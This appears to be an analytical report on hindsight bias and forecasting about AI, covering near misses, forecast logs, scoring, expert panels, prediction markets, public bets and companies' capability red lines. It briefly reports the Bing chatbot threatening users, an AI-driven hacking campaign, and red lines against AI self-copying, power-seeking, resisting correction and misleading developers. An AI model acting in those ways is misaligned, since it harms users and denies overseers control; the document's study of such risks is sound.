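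A year later AI's role was even harder to determine. Landymore writes of hacks that were "AI-powered or suspected-to-be-AI-powered". *AI #195* (Zvi, 2026) described another weekly rise in cyber incidents, most of which came with assurances that no attack had taken place. The explanations included AI use overloading one system and a rushed software repair crashing another. If these explanations are right, some of the disruption came from the effort to adapt.

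An older example shows how such a period can look smooth in hindsight. Kapoor and Narayanan recall that in the early years of the internet, 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines. Companies responded with better software, automated testing and rewards for people who reported flaws, and today few people think of the internet's arrival as a security crisis. But Kapoor and Narayanan insist that such transitions "were not smooth or painless", and add that government action might have reduced the harm.

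Most institutions kept working from 2023 to 2026, but often with delays, burdens that fell on particular people, and some problems that were still growing. This record falls short of the smooth absorption that the argument assumes. Nobody seems to have tested whether people now remember these years as smoother than they were.

### Size, speed and reversibility

The argument also assumes that the next advances will resemble the last ones. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor on the forum LessWrong, accepts many of their points about benchmarks and slow adoption but denies that these make AI comparable to earlier technologies. Thompson similarly objects that cars changed the world but "did not transform themselves into fighter jets and coronaviruses".

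Future advances may differ from past ones in size. A chatbot that writes essays forces schools to change their assignments. An AI system that could do most office work would put pressure on schools, employers, tax systems and welfare programs at once, and these normally rely on one another in a crisis. A harmless result can also be a sign that something larger is possible. Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted by Mowshowitz, compares the Riemann proof to a private company announcing that it has made a million tons of partly enriched uranium. The material isn't weapons-grade, but the same process might enrich it further. The comparison holds only if the methods behind the proof carry over to more dangerous work, which is the main point in dispute.

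Speed matters because slow adoption protects people only from effects that require adoption. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that deliberate misuse doesn't require it. A hospital may need years to introduce an AI system safely, but "an attacker does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption". They also estimate that rivals can match the most advanced systems within months, so they favor strengthening defenses everywhere over trying to keep the technology scarce. Yet they wrote in May 2026 that the US government had still taken no concrete action even on measures that people on both sides of the debate support, such as transparency and auditing.

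The most important difference may be that past mistakes could be reversed. A school can withdraw a bad AI policy, and a court can fine a lawyer and correct the record. Society learned from these mistakes because it could make them and carry on. Nobody can withdraw a dangerous virus after its release, and it may be just as hard to regain control of an AI system that can resist correction. Learning from experience doesn't work when a single failure would be permanent, even if it worked well for earlier advances.

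Future advances won't necessarily differ from past ones in all three ways. Many will probably be useful, disruptive for some people and fairly slow to spread, as the last ones were, and past experience is a good guide to advances of that kind.

### How a lucky escape comes to look like resilience

A near miss is an event that had a real chance of ending in disaster but by luck did not. In the first experiment in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008), students and NASA staff and contractors read that a space mission manager's decisions had led to a success, a near miss or a failure, and then rated the manager. They rated the manager similarly after a near miss and a success, and clearly lower after a failure, even though a manager who escapes disaster by luck may have made the same mistake as one who doesn't.

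Further experiments tested whether near misses change what people do next. Participants had to choose between a safer and a riskier course for a vehicle on Mars. Dillon and Tinsley gave one group data on past failures and another group the same data plus a paragraph about near misses. Those who read the extra paragraph were more willing to take the risk. They felt safer, although the calculated chance of failure had not necessarily changed.

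Feeling safer after a near miss can be reasonable. If nobody knows how dangerous something is, each harmless outcome is some evidence that the danger is low. Dillon and Tinsley considered this as an explanation for why people feel safer. It works less well when people already have good data on the risk, because one more harmless outcome should then barely change their estimate. Good data on AI risk are scarce, so some reassurance is reasonable, but it is hard to know how much.

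Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) found in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* that people who see a near miss as a disaster that did not occur underestimate the danger and take more risks, while those who see it as a disaster that almost happened take more precautions. The pattern appeared in decisions about hurricanes, cruises and deep-water oil drilling.

In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot began making threats and declarations of love during long conversations, and Microsoft responded by limiting each conversation to five exchanges. Describing this only as a problem that Microsoft fixed within days, without serious harm, would leave out the role of luck. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that the developers had evidently not expected conversations to last more than a few turns. They list this among failures that "seem extremely obvious in hindsight" but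 that testing did not catch, and add that fortunately the application was not highly consequential.

The same choice arises with more serious events. After a July 2026 security incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, the analyst Brian Jackson told Fortune that the incident did not prove that AI had become an independent intelligence. That may be right, but an incident can be a warning without proving that. To decide whether this one was a near miss, investigators have to ask what stopped it from becoming worse and whether that would work again.

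### What ten harmless advances can show

Suppose a society is equally likely to be resilient or fragile. A resilient society has a 99% chance of absorbing an ordinary AI advance and a 95% chance of absorbing a much larger one. For a fragile society, the chances are 95% and 50%. Before any evidence comes in, the chance that the society would absorb a much larger advance is the average of 95% and 50%, or 72.5%.

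Ten ordinary advances then pass without serious harm. A resilient society had a 90% chance of such a run (0.99¹⁰), and a fragile one had a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰). The probability that the society is resilient therefore rises from 50% to about 60%, and its chance of absorbing a large advance becomes

(0.60 × 0.95) + (0.40 × 0.50) = 0.77.

Ten successes in a row have reduced the chance of failure only from 27.5% to 23%. The evidence is weak because a fragile society would usually have absorbed the same ten advances. If it handled ordinary advances as well as a resilient one, the ten successes would provide no evidence about large ones. Absorbing a single large advance would raise the probability of resilience from 60% to 74%, a larger increase than the ten ordinary advances produced together.

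The percentages are invented. Someone who thinks resilient and fragile societies differ more than the percentages imply in how they handle ordinary advances will learn more from seeing past advances absorbed smoothly. Anyone who relies on the past to predict how society will handle future advances should be able to say what a fragile society would have done differently in 2023.

### What survival can show

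Nobody can look back on a disaster that killed everyone, which is a problem for the way some people extend the argument to extinction, reasoning that humanity has survived every technology so far. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom called this gap in the record the "anthropic shadow" in a 2010 paper, and argued that it leads people to underestimate the risk of extinction.

Imagine 1,000 planets whose inhabitants develop a dangerous technology. On half of them it has a 1% chance of killing everyone, and on the other half a 50% chance. Afterward, about 495 of the safer planets and 250 of the more dangerous ones still have inhabitants. All the survivors, including those who had only a 50% chance of surviving, can truthfully say that nothing has wiped them out.

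Philosophers disagree about whether the survivors should treat their survival as evidence of safety. Some say they should not, because anyone able to examine the record was certain to find that they had survived. Others say they should, because the inhabitants were not certain to be there to examine it. *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (Teruji Thomas, 2024) defends the use of the historical record. The second view seems more convincing here, since an inhabitant could have worked out beforehand that survival would be more likely on a safe planet. But it offers only modest comfort. About 66% of the surviving planets are of the safer kind, up from 50% at the start, which still leaves a third of the survivors on a dangerous one.

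This dispute matters less for AI than it might seem to. Hardly anyone thinks that GPT-3 or the first version of ChatGPT could have killed everyone. Optimists and pessimists would both have predicted that humanity would survive these systems, so its survival is not evidence for either view. And for harms that leave witnesses, such as fraud or lost jobs, people can examine the record directly.

### Measuring adaptation in advance

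The argument from past adaptation would be much stronger if people defined success before each advance. Otherwise "society absorbed it" can mean anything from "no one was hurt" to "civilization did not collapse". Researchers would need a rule for which advances to include, so that they could not pick only the ones that went well. They would also need to specify which harms to track, and in which groups, and to record near misses.

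One useful measure compares the time institutions take to develop a working response to an advance with the time between advances. If a response takes 18 months and a major advance arrives every six months, institutions will be dealing with about three at once. If advances start arriving every three months and institutions work no faster, they will be dealing with six. A single policy may cover several advances, which would shorten the queue, but a growing queue would be a clear sign that institutions were no longer keeping up as they had in the past.

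Measuring how quickly people respond to an AI advance requires fixing both the starting point and the test of success in advance. OpenAI introduced parental controls about 34 months after it released ChatGPT, but it released GPT-4 in less than four. That makes the response look very slow, though the delay is much shorter if measured from the first widely reported death. A response should also count only if it works. For courts, that might mean the share of filings with invented cases falls below a stated level. For security, it might mean small hospitals repair a newly discovered flaw before attackers usually exploit it.

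Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan have begun some of this work by founding a research organization to measure how fast AI spreads, what slows it down and how close it is to improving itself. The 2025 guide describes plans for an early warning system that would show when AI has crossed capability thresholds in different fields, and joint efforts to agree on indicators with people who expect much faster change. It also notes that the two sides disagree even about things they could observe now, such as how quickly people are adopting AI. Until they agree on such facts, each side can look back on the same year and conclude that it went as expected.

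## Keeping a record: forecast logs, expert panels, markets and bets

One remedy for hindsight bias is to work out how events could have gone differently. Roese and Vohs call this "consider the opposite" and single it out as consistently effective, whereas warning mock jurors about the bias mostly failed. But the exercise can't recover a forgotten estimate, so people who want to know what they expected also have to write it down beforehand.

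### Considering other outcomes

In a 1988 study by Hal Arkes and colleagues, giving a reason for each competing diagnosis reduced physicians' hindsight bias but did not eliminate it. The possible diagnoses included alcohol withdrawal, brain injury and Alzheimer's disease. Having to argue for Alzheimer's disease presumably reminded the physicians of the symptoms that fit it.

Two or three alternative outcomes are enough, because struggling to find a tenth makes them all look far-fetched. Struggling to explain the actual outcome can also reduce the bias, since people find it less predictable after trying to give ten explanations than after giving two. A person who feels sure that ChatGPT was bound to succeed could try to list ten reasons why, and may feel less sure if that proves hard.

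Some thoughts about what might have been can make hindsight bias worse. "If she had trained harder, she would have won" describes a different result, but it also gives a neat explanation for the real one. Likewise, "without neural networks, AlphaGo would have lost" can make it seem that neural networks guaranteed the win.

It is unclear whether expertise protects people from hindsight bias. Experts may make better forecasts, which leaves less room for distortion, and may remember their forecasts better. The 1991 meta-analysis found less bias among experts, but the 2004 one, which defined expertise more strictly, found no relation between expertise and bias. AI researchers also know more facts that could explain a surprise after it happens, which might cancel any advantage.

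### How to write a forecast

The forecast "Driverless taxis will soon be everywhere" is vague enough to fit almost any outcome. The table shows how someone might rewrite it as one with a fixed meaning. The probabilities are illustrative.

| Part | Example, written on December 5, 2026 |
|---|---|
| Event | Waymo gives at least 1 million paid driverless rides in the United States in one week |
| Date | By December 31, 2027 |
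| Probability | 60% |
| Resolution criteria | Waymo or Alphabet publishes the figure by January 31, 2028. Rides with an employee in the car do not count. If neither company publishes such a figure, the forecast counts as wrong. |
| Reasons | Ridership grew quickly until spring 2026, and Waymo is in 15 cities. Safety problems on freeways may slow it down. |
| What would change the forecast | If freeway rides are still suspended in June 2027, 35%. If Waymo reports 800,000 weekly rides by then, 80%. |

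People most often leave out the last two rows. Recording the reasons helps separate insight from luck, because a forecast can come true for a reason its author never considered. Stating in advance what would change the forecast makes it harder to dismiss evidence against it. The author should also send a copy to someone else or post it where edits are recorded.

Ajeya Cotra, who wrote the 2020 report on biological anchors, registered forecasts on December 13, 2024, and graded them a year later in Planned Obsolescence. She had slightly overestimated progress on almost every benchmark and greatly underestimated revenue. She forecast combined annualized revenue of about $17 billion for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and the actual figure was about $30.5 billion.

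Cotra first thought she had misread the question as asking for total revenue in 2025, which did come to about $17 billion. She withdrew that explanation when she realized she must have produced her number by multiplying the survey's figure for 2024. If she had forgotten her method, she could have mistaken a bad miss for a nearly perfect forecast. She also had the impression that in earlier years she had made the opposite mistake, underestimating benchmark scores and overestimating practical usefulness, but she couldn't check because she had recorded no clear predictions then.

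Cotra's forecasts for the end of 2026 show how hard it is to write good resolution criteria. She gave a 10% chance that AI research would be almost fully automated, meaning that the leading company could fire all its technical staff and slow down by less than 25%. This criterion is precise, but no company will run the test. She was also about 80% sure that AI would still be unable to write, "from scratch", a paper fit for a top journal or conference in mathematics or theoretical computer science. The Riemann proof makes this forecast hard to grade, because Alpöge supplied the plan and Cotra did not define "from scratch".

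Even an informal record can keep an old opinion separate from a new one. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) recalls claiming a year earlier that no language model could yet match the top humans in social and political forecasting. He thinks this was probably true at the time and says he has since changed his mind. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) revisits an article he published in March 2025, which many readers had accused of repeating company hype. He finds that its figures for the end of 2026 were too low.

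### Scoring a forecast

The usual way to grade a probability is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950:

score = (p − o)²,

where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% gets 0.25 every time.

Cotra was about 80% sure that AI would solve the hardest problem at the 2026 mathematical olympiad. Several systems earned perfect scores that July, so the score for her forecast is (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04. If AI had failed, her forecast's score would have been (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64.

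Squaring the error means that forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. Someone who believes 80% and says 80% can expect an average score of 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. If they say 100% instead, they can expect 0.20, which is worse. Statisticians call a rule with this property a proper scoring rule. Witkowski et al. (2021) trace such rules to meteorologists in the 1950s, who used them to encourage truthful forecasts and to compare forecasters.

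A Brier score is accurate only if it uses the forecast that was actually made. A forecaster who gave a 2.3% chance to an AI winning olympiad gold by July 2025 should get 0.95, close to the worst possible score of 1. If they misremember their forecast as 30%, they will give themselves 0.49.

A single score is also weak evidence of skill. Suppose a certain kind of event happens 70% of the time, and one forecaster always says 70% while another always says 60%. The better forecaster will lead by only 0.01 points per question on average. It would take about 340 independent questions for that lead to be twice its typical random error. Few people will ever make 340 forecasts about AI, which is one reason to collect forecasts from many people.

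### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute launched its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP, in June 2025 and plans to run it for at least three years. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that 339 experts completed at least one of the first three surveys: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. The panel also includes 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public.

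About once a month, panelists answer five or six questions and explain their answers. For a quantity such as a benchmark score, they usually give a middle forecast and a range they think has a 50% chance of containing the result. Experts receive about $167 per survey, and there are prizes for accuracy and for good explanations. The institute shows panelists the resolution criteria before they answer. It later checks the forecasts against outside data or, for some questions, against what the panel says at that time.

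This design avoids two weaknesses of the AI Impacts surveys, which mostly reached different people each time and could not always settle whether a milestone had been met. However, the experts who responded were not representative of those invited. Among respondents, 28% had ties to effective altruism, a movement with a strong interest in AI risk, compared with 14% of invitees, and only 8% worked at a leading AI company, compared with 18% of invitees. Murphy and colleagues reweighted the answers to correct for this and their main results hardly changed, though weighting can't correct for differences that nobody measured.

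### The wording error of 2025

One question in the first survey presented slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by the end of 2030. The institute reported in November 2025 that the average expert saw "a 23% chance" that the world would most closely match the rapid one. But the experts had predicted what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose each scenario in 2030, and a share of votes is different from a probability. For example, a candidate likely to get 55% of the vote may have a 90% chance of winning.

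Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 20% chance. If it happens, she expects 90% of the panel to say so, and if it doesn't, she expects 10% to choose it anyway. Her best prediction of the vote share is

(0.20 × 90%) + (0.80 × 10%) = 26%.

A second expert, who thinks the panel will split 26 to 74 whatever happens, would give the same answer, so nobody can infer an expert's belief from the answer. The best answer also depends on the scoring rule. Under squared error, the first expert should answer 26%, but if the institute scored the absolute distance from the result, she should answer 10%, the share she expects in the likelier case.

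titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, credits another reader, Yarrow Bouchard, with first noticing the mistake. The institute accepted the criticism and changed the wording in three places. The corrected text says that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario. This fixes the description but not the data, because some panelists probably misread the question too. At least one superforecaster admitted doing so.

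The institute asked the question indirectly because people may disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, but anyone can count the panel's votes. It also pointed out that each of its five main findings rested on several pieces of evidence, which is a fair point, since the error affected one question out of 18. titotal suggests asking panelists for their own probability first, then adding a second question that the institute can score.

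Copies of the original version still circulate, so someone in 2030 could easily quote the 23% as the chance experts gave to rapid progress. The same risk applies to later surveys. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts how likely most panelists were to agree before 2100 that AGI existed, and in what year they would agree if they did. The median answers were 80% and 2050. The heading of the institute's summary gives 2050 as the median forecast for AGI, but that date leaves out the 20% chance that AGI does not arrive before 2100. With that chance included, the probability of AGI reaches 50% in roughly 2057.

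Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) makes a similar complaint about the institute's summary of an earlier survey. Good Judgment supplies superforecasters to clients, so it has an interest in how people see them, but anyone who quotes a panel should still check the question it answered.

### Forecasting platforms and prediction markets

On a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay, for example, $1 if an event happens and nothing otherwise. A price of 30 cents suggests a probability of about 30%, because traders who think the event is more likely can expect to profit by buying. Platforms such as Metaculus combine users' probabilities without trading. Both keep a dated history that participants cannot rewrite, which makes them useful against hindsight bias.

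Alexander (2026), in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, describes 2026 as the year prediction markets grew from an obscure hobby into a multibillion-dollar industry. But the money is spread unevenly, and a price from a market with few traders may reflect one person's guess. Prices can also understate the probability of distant events. If savings earn 4% a year, a contract that is certain to pay $1 in five years is worth only about 82 cents today, unless the market pays interest.

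A small number of forecasters can also make a past expectation look more solid than it was. In November 2025, a Metaculus question about the six unsolved Millennium problems showed a median date of December 2059 for the Riemann hypothesis, based on answers from only 21 people. The proof came a year later. A headline saying "forecasters expected it in 2059" would be based on that small group, some of whom may not have looked at the question for years.

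Ambiguous wording is harder to spot than thin participation. *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (isinlor, 2020) had 230 forecasters and stood at 38% in November 2025. The title leaves open whether a proof that a mathematician planned and an AI system completed would count, so two users could have agreed completely about the future of mathematics and still given different answers. Platforms work hard on detailed rules for such cases but still have to cancel some questions. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, complains that markets cover only a small number of popular questions and are "constantly trying to screw you over by gaming resolution criteria".

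### Public bets

A public bet adds an opponent who has a reason to remember the terms. In February 2022, Yudkowsky and Christiano bet on whether an AI system would be able to win gold at one of the mathematical olympiads from 2022 to 2025. Yudkowsky gave this at least 16% and Christiano less than 8%. The stake was credit as a forecaster, measured in bits. Yudkowsky gained log₂(0.16/0.08), or one bit, from the gold medals of July 2025. If AI had failed, Christiano would have gained only log₂(0.92/0.84), or 0.13 bits, because both men thought failure was more likely.

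Christiano also gave AI less than a 4% chance of solving the hardest problem in any of those years, and set a rule for deciding which problem that was. It would normally be the sixth, but the third if the third was in combinatorics and the sixth in algebra. Those conditions held in 2024, so the third problem counted as the hardest. A Google system failed to solve it but did solve the sixth, which only five contestants managed. The system also took up to three days on some problems. Without the rule from 2022, the two sides could have argued at length over whether the result counted.

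Before the result, Christiano wrote down what a gold medal would change. His probability of transformative AI by 2040, meaning AI with effects on the scale of the industrial revolution, might rise from 25% to about 40%. Since he gave gold an 8% chance, the absence of a medal should have lowered it only slightly, to

(0.25 − 0.08 × 0.40) / 0.92 = 23.7%.

Anyone who later asks whether losing changed his wider view can compare his new probability with the one he promised.

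The economist Bryan Caplan, who had a long record of winning public bets, gave ChatGPT one of his midterm exams in January 2023 and graded it a D. He then bet Matthew Barnett, the author of the Metaculus question on the MATH benchmark, that no AI would earn A's on five out of six of his exams by January 2029. GPT-4 got an A on the same midterm that March. Some readers objected that the published answers might have been in its training data, so Caplan tried a new exam, and it got another A. He said that he now expected to lose, with almost six years left on the bet, and that AI enthusiasts were finally right after decades of false alarms.

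In June 2022 Scott Alexander bet a reader called Vitor that image generators would be able to follow complicated instructions by June 2025. The test had five prompts, such as a stained-glass picture of a woman in a library with a raven on her shoulder holding a key in its mouth. To win, Alexander needed at least one correct picture in ten tries on three of the five prompts. Three months later he announced that he had won, based on a Google system's pictures, which showed robots in place of people. Many readers and a team of professional raters disagreed, and Alexander withdrew the claim. In 2025 a new OpenAI model drew the scenes correctly, and Vitor conceded.

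Alexander's early announcement shows that even a detailed bet can leave room for wishful grading. He and Vitor had agreed on the prompts and named Gwern to judge any dispute, but they hadn't decided whether a robot could stand in for a woman. Vitor also conceded only the point about the pictures, not Alexander's broader view that larger models would overcome this kind of weakness.

Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage agreed at the end of 2024 to have a panel of judges settle their bet about what AI will be able to do by the end of 2027. The bet covers ten tasks, including following the plot of a new film, writing 10,000 lines of bug-free code, and making scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize. If AI can do at least eight, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. Otherwise Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. Someone who cared only about the money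 would need to be more than 91% sure of winning to take Brundage's side. Brundage may also have valued the publicity or been happy to support the charity, so the odds are a poor guide to how likely he thought he was to win. The judges will find it hard to decide which discoveries deserve a Nobel, since people disagree about this even for human work.

In a bet on whether the world will end, the side predicting the end could never collect, so the other side has to pay in advance. In 2017 Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky will owe him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI has not ended the world by January 1, 2030.

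### Language models as witnesses to the past

It is too late to collect forecasts that people didn't make in 2023, but a language model might offer evidence of what seemed likely then. If the model's training data end in October 2023 (its cutoff), they don't cover what came next.

*Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* introduced the CUSP test in 2026, and its results give reasons to doubt that AI models can forecast scientific advances. The test contains 17,429 questions about 4,760 advances from January 2024 to March 2026. On yes-or-no questions about advances after their cutoffs, none of the six models got more than 52.6% right, compared with 50% for random guessing. Answering "no" every time would have scored 57%, though nobody could have known beforehand that "no" would be right so often.

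The models were also overconfident on these questions, and they usually predicted that advances would come later than they did. The median delay ranged from four months to more than two years. For example, the best score on OSWorld, a benchmark of computer tasks, was 79.6% in April 2026. It reached 83% in May, but every model predicted a later date.

These late dates resemble the experts' errors about language milestones, but a model's forecast is a new guess based on old text and need not match what anyone believed at the time. Researchers' own writing from 2023 is better evidence of what they expected then.

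A model may also know about events after its published cutoff, because these dates are sometimes only estimates and further training may add newer facts. *AI forecasting in 2026* warns that tests on questions with known answers are prone to such errors. CUSP shows little sign of models simply remembering outcomes, since GPT-5.4 got about 50% of the yes-or-no questions right both before and after its cutoff. But a model that does no better on events it may have read about is a poor source on the past for other reasons.

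Newer forecasting systems are much better than the models in CUSP. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that a team of ten professional forecasters beat the ten best bots, also scored as a team, by only 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be chance. The questions were still open when the bots answered, so no outcome could leak. The most promising use of such systems is therefore to collect their forecasts now and store them. Alexander notes that hiring superforecasters for one problem used to take weeks and cost thousands of dollars. An AI forecast is cheap enough to save alongside almost any decision, although it records a model's prediction rather than what people expected.

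### Finding hindsight language in the news

A reader can also look for hindsight in what people write after an event. *BAIT* (Fettach and De Bie, 2026) tests whether language models can do this automatically. Trained annotators searched 50 English news articles for nine kinds of language likely to trigger a bias in readers. Their instructions define hindsight language as presenting a known outcome as having been obvious beforehand while playing down the uncertainty at the time. A typical example is "Anyone could have seen this coming." A passage does not count if it says that analysts were divided and that the critics turned out to be right.

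Hindsight language appeared in 11 of the 50 articles. The two annotators agreed more on which articles contained it than they did for any of the other eight kinds of language, scoring 0.63 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. But they agreed less on which exact words conveyed it than they did for any other kind. This makes sense if hindsight depends on how a whole passage treats the past.

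Six language models, each given ten annotated articles as examples, found hindsight language in an average of 7.5 articles. Claude Opus 4.8 found it in only 1.7. The models were poor at locating biased passages in general, with less than half the agreement that the two annotators reached. The models got only a one-line definition of each bias, while the annotators had full instructions, so better guidance might help. The comparison between models is rough because there were only 11 positive articles.

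The articles covered subjects such as COVID-19, climate change and the war in Ukraine, so nobody yet knows how well the method would work on AI news. It also detects wording, not false memories. If a journalist writes that every expert expected the Riemann proof, a program can flag the sentence, but someone still has to look up what the experts had forecast.

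## Capability red lines set in advance

A written forecast records what people expected, but it does not commit them to do anything. A capability red line is an AI ability identified in advance as one that should trigger a stated response or that developers should never reach. For example, someone might forecast a 10% chance that a chatbot will be able to help a beginner make a biological weapon by 2027. A red line on that ability would require the company to block such help as soon as it became possible, regardless of the forecast.

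The people who apply a red line usually know more about the ability than those who drew it. They have watched earlier models come close to it, they can explain how the new model works, and they may find the ability unremarkable. The line holds them to a decision made while the ability still seemed alarming.

### If-then commitments and international calls

Holden Karnofsky, who later joined Anthropic, described the basic form in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment. A developer commits to having certain safeguards if its model has a certain ability. In his main example, if a model can walk a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, its developer must make sure users cannot easily get that help.

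People who disagree about when an AI ability will arrive can still accept a red line for it, because anyone who thinks the ability is decades away doesn't expect the rule to restrict them for now. This is also a weakness, because a company that accepted the rule for that reason may want to drop it when it becomes a burden.

In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists, including Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, proposed five international red lines after a meeting in Beijing. They said no AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval and help, seek undue power, help people build weapons of mass destruction, carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on its own, or mislead its developers about any of these. In September 2025, more than 200 prominent people signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which urged governments to agree on enforceable lines by the end of 2026. Governments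 had not done so by early December 2026.

The Beijing statement listed abilities but included no tests for them and named no one to decide whether a line had been crossed. By Anthropic's account, AI did most of the work in a 2025 hacking campaign. One could argue that this crossed the line on cyberattacks, or that it did not, because humans still did some of the work.

### The parts of a red line

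A company can apply a red line only if it has decided who does what. The table shows the parts of one red line in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company's voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks.

| Part | Anthropic's line on automated AI research, July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Ability | AI could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or automation of research has probably helped to double the pace of AI progress |
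| Test | No fixed test. Anthropic judges from the evidence it has. |
| Response | Ambitious security projects, logs of all critical development work, systematic checks of its models' behavior, stronger internal attacks on its own safeguards, and risk reports with outside review |
| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy |
| Who may change the rule | The same two people propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust |

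The last two rows are a weak point, because the people who decide what to do about a risk can also propose moving the line. The trust provides a partial check. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the trustees have no financial stake in the company and generally elect a majority of the board. But under the policy, the board must consult the trust about a change and doesn't need its consent.

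### When the planned response followed

Anthropic's red line on biological and chemical weapons worked as intended, at least at first. The original policy of September 2023 set the line at models that would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with sources such as search engines and textbooks. The current wording is more specific and covers AI that can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use weapons that could cause catastrophic damage.

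In October 2024, Anthropic published plans for the safeguards this would require. The plans had four layers: limits on access, programs that screen requests and answers as they happen, slower and more thorough monitoring afterward, and procedures for fixing any way around the protections. A version of the company's *Responsible Scaling Policy* from this period allowed it to deploy a model only if the model was far enough below the line or the required safeguards were in place.

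Anthropic switched the safeguards on in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4, because it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the line, though it had not established that it had. By September 2026 there was less doubt. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, judges that the model has crossed this line but not the next, which concerns new kinds of weapon. Anthropic released the general version with the same biological safeguards as its predecessor.

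However, a response can happen as planned and still work badly. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's summary of the company document of that name, notes that Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its screening for these weapons.

OpenAI had a similar experience with its own red line. Its Preparedness Framework of December 2023 set the line at help that would let anyone with basic training in a relevant field create a biological or chemical threat. The April 2025 version specified known threats and measured a model's help against the tools available in 2021. That July, OpenAI treated its new ChatGPT agent as over the line and activated the planned safeguards, although it had no definitive evidence that the system could give a novice that much help. But the April revision had also removed a separate line on persuasion, which OpenAI chose to handle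 through other policies.

Google DeepMind set a warning level below its red line for cyberattacks. In May 2024 the red line was AI that would let an amateur carry out severe attacks, such as disrupting critical infrastructure. In February 2025 the company changed it to AI that cuts the cost of high-impact attacks by a factor of ten or more. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the warning level that spring but not the red line, and Google reported that it was speeding up work on safeguards. A warning level gives a company time to prepare, and also a chance to change the red line before a model reaches it.

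### How Anthropic rewrote its line on AI research

Anthropic has repeatedly revised its red line on AI research. The concern is that AI could speed up the development of better AI until people can no longer keep up with the risks. The table is based on the company's published record of changes.

| Date | What would cross the line |
|---|---|
| September 2023 | No line on AI research, but one on AI that can copy itself and adapt on its own |
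| October 2024 | AI that can significantly advance AI development. The ability to copy itself now only prompts further tests. |
| March 2025 | Two lines: AI that can fully automate entry-level AI research, and AI that dramatically speeds up the rate of effective scaling |
| February 2026 | AI that compresses two years of progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one |
| April 2026 | The same doubling, with a clarification that it means progress in AI's abilities, not researchers' productivity |
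| July 2026 | A doubling does not count if overall progress is steady or slowing, even if it would be far slower without AI |

Effective scaling combines computing power with better methods. In Anthropic's example, each normally grows threefold a year, so effective scaling grows ninefold. Doubling the pace would fit two years of growth into one, an 81-fold increase (9 × 9).

The July revision excludes some cases where AI makes a large difference. Suppose progress would have fallen to half its old pace without AI tools, and the tools bring it back to the old pace. AI has then doubled the pace progress would otherwise have had, but it has not crossed the line. Anthropic's reason is that progress might then stay steady instead of accelerating, and the line is meant to detect the start of runaway self-improvement.

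These changes came as the company was finding it harder to show that its models were below the line. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the entry-level line, but wrote that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgment than the company would like. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that most of the relevant tests were uninformative because models were scoring too high on them. In its risk report that month, Anthropic therefore judged ability mainly from a survey of 16 employees.

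Two weeks after that decision, Anthropic replaced the whole policy. The new one changed the planned response to a capability much more than the capability that would trigger it. Since its first policy, in September 2023, the company had committed not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. The new policy separated what Anthropic planned to do itself from stricter measures that it recommended for the whole industry. Anthropic wrote of the stricter measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

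### Crossing the line in November 2026

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report covered its models up to July 15, a week after the latest revision. Anthropic found signs that progress had accelerated, but by less than a factor of two. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR, which had access to a private version of the report, calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's figures. If the normal increase is ninefold a year, a factor of 1.97 would make it about 76-fold, short of the 81-fold needed for a factor of two.

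METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the line. Most of the researchers involved at both organizations leaned toward thinking it had not. The uncertainty is much larger than the gap between 1.97 and 2. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR's later estimate was also about double the earlier pace, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times.

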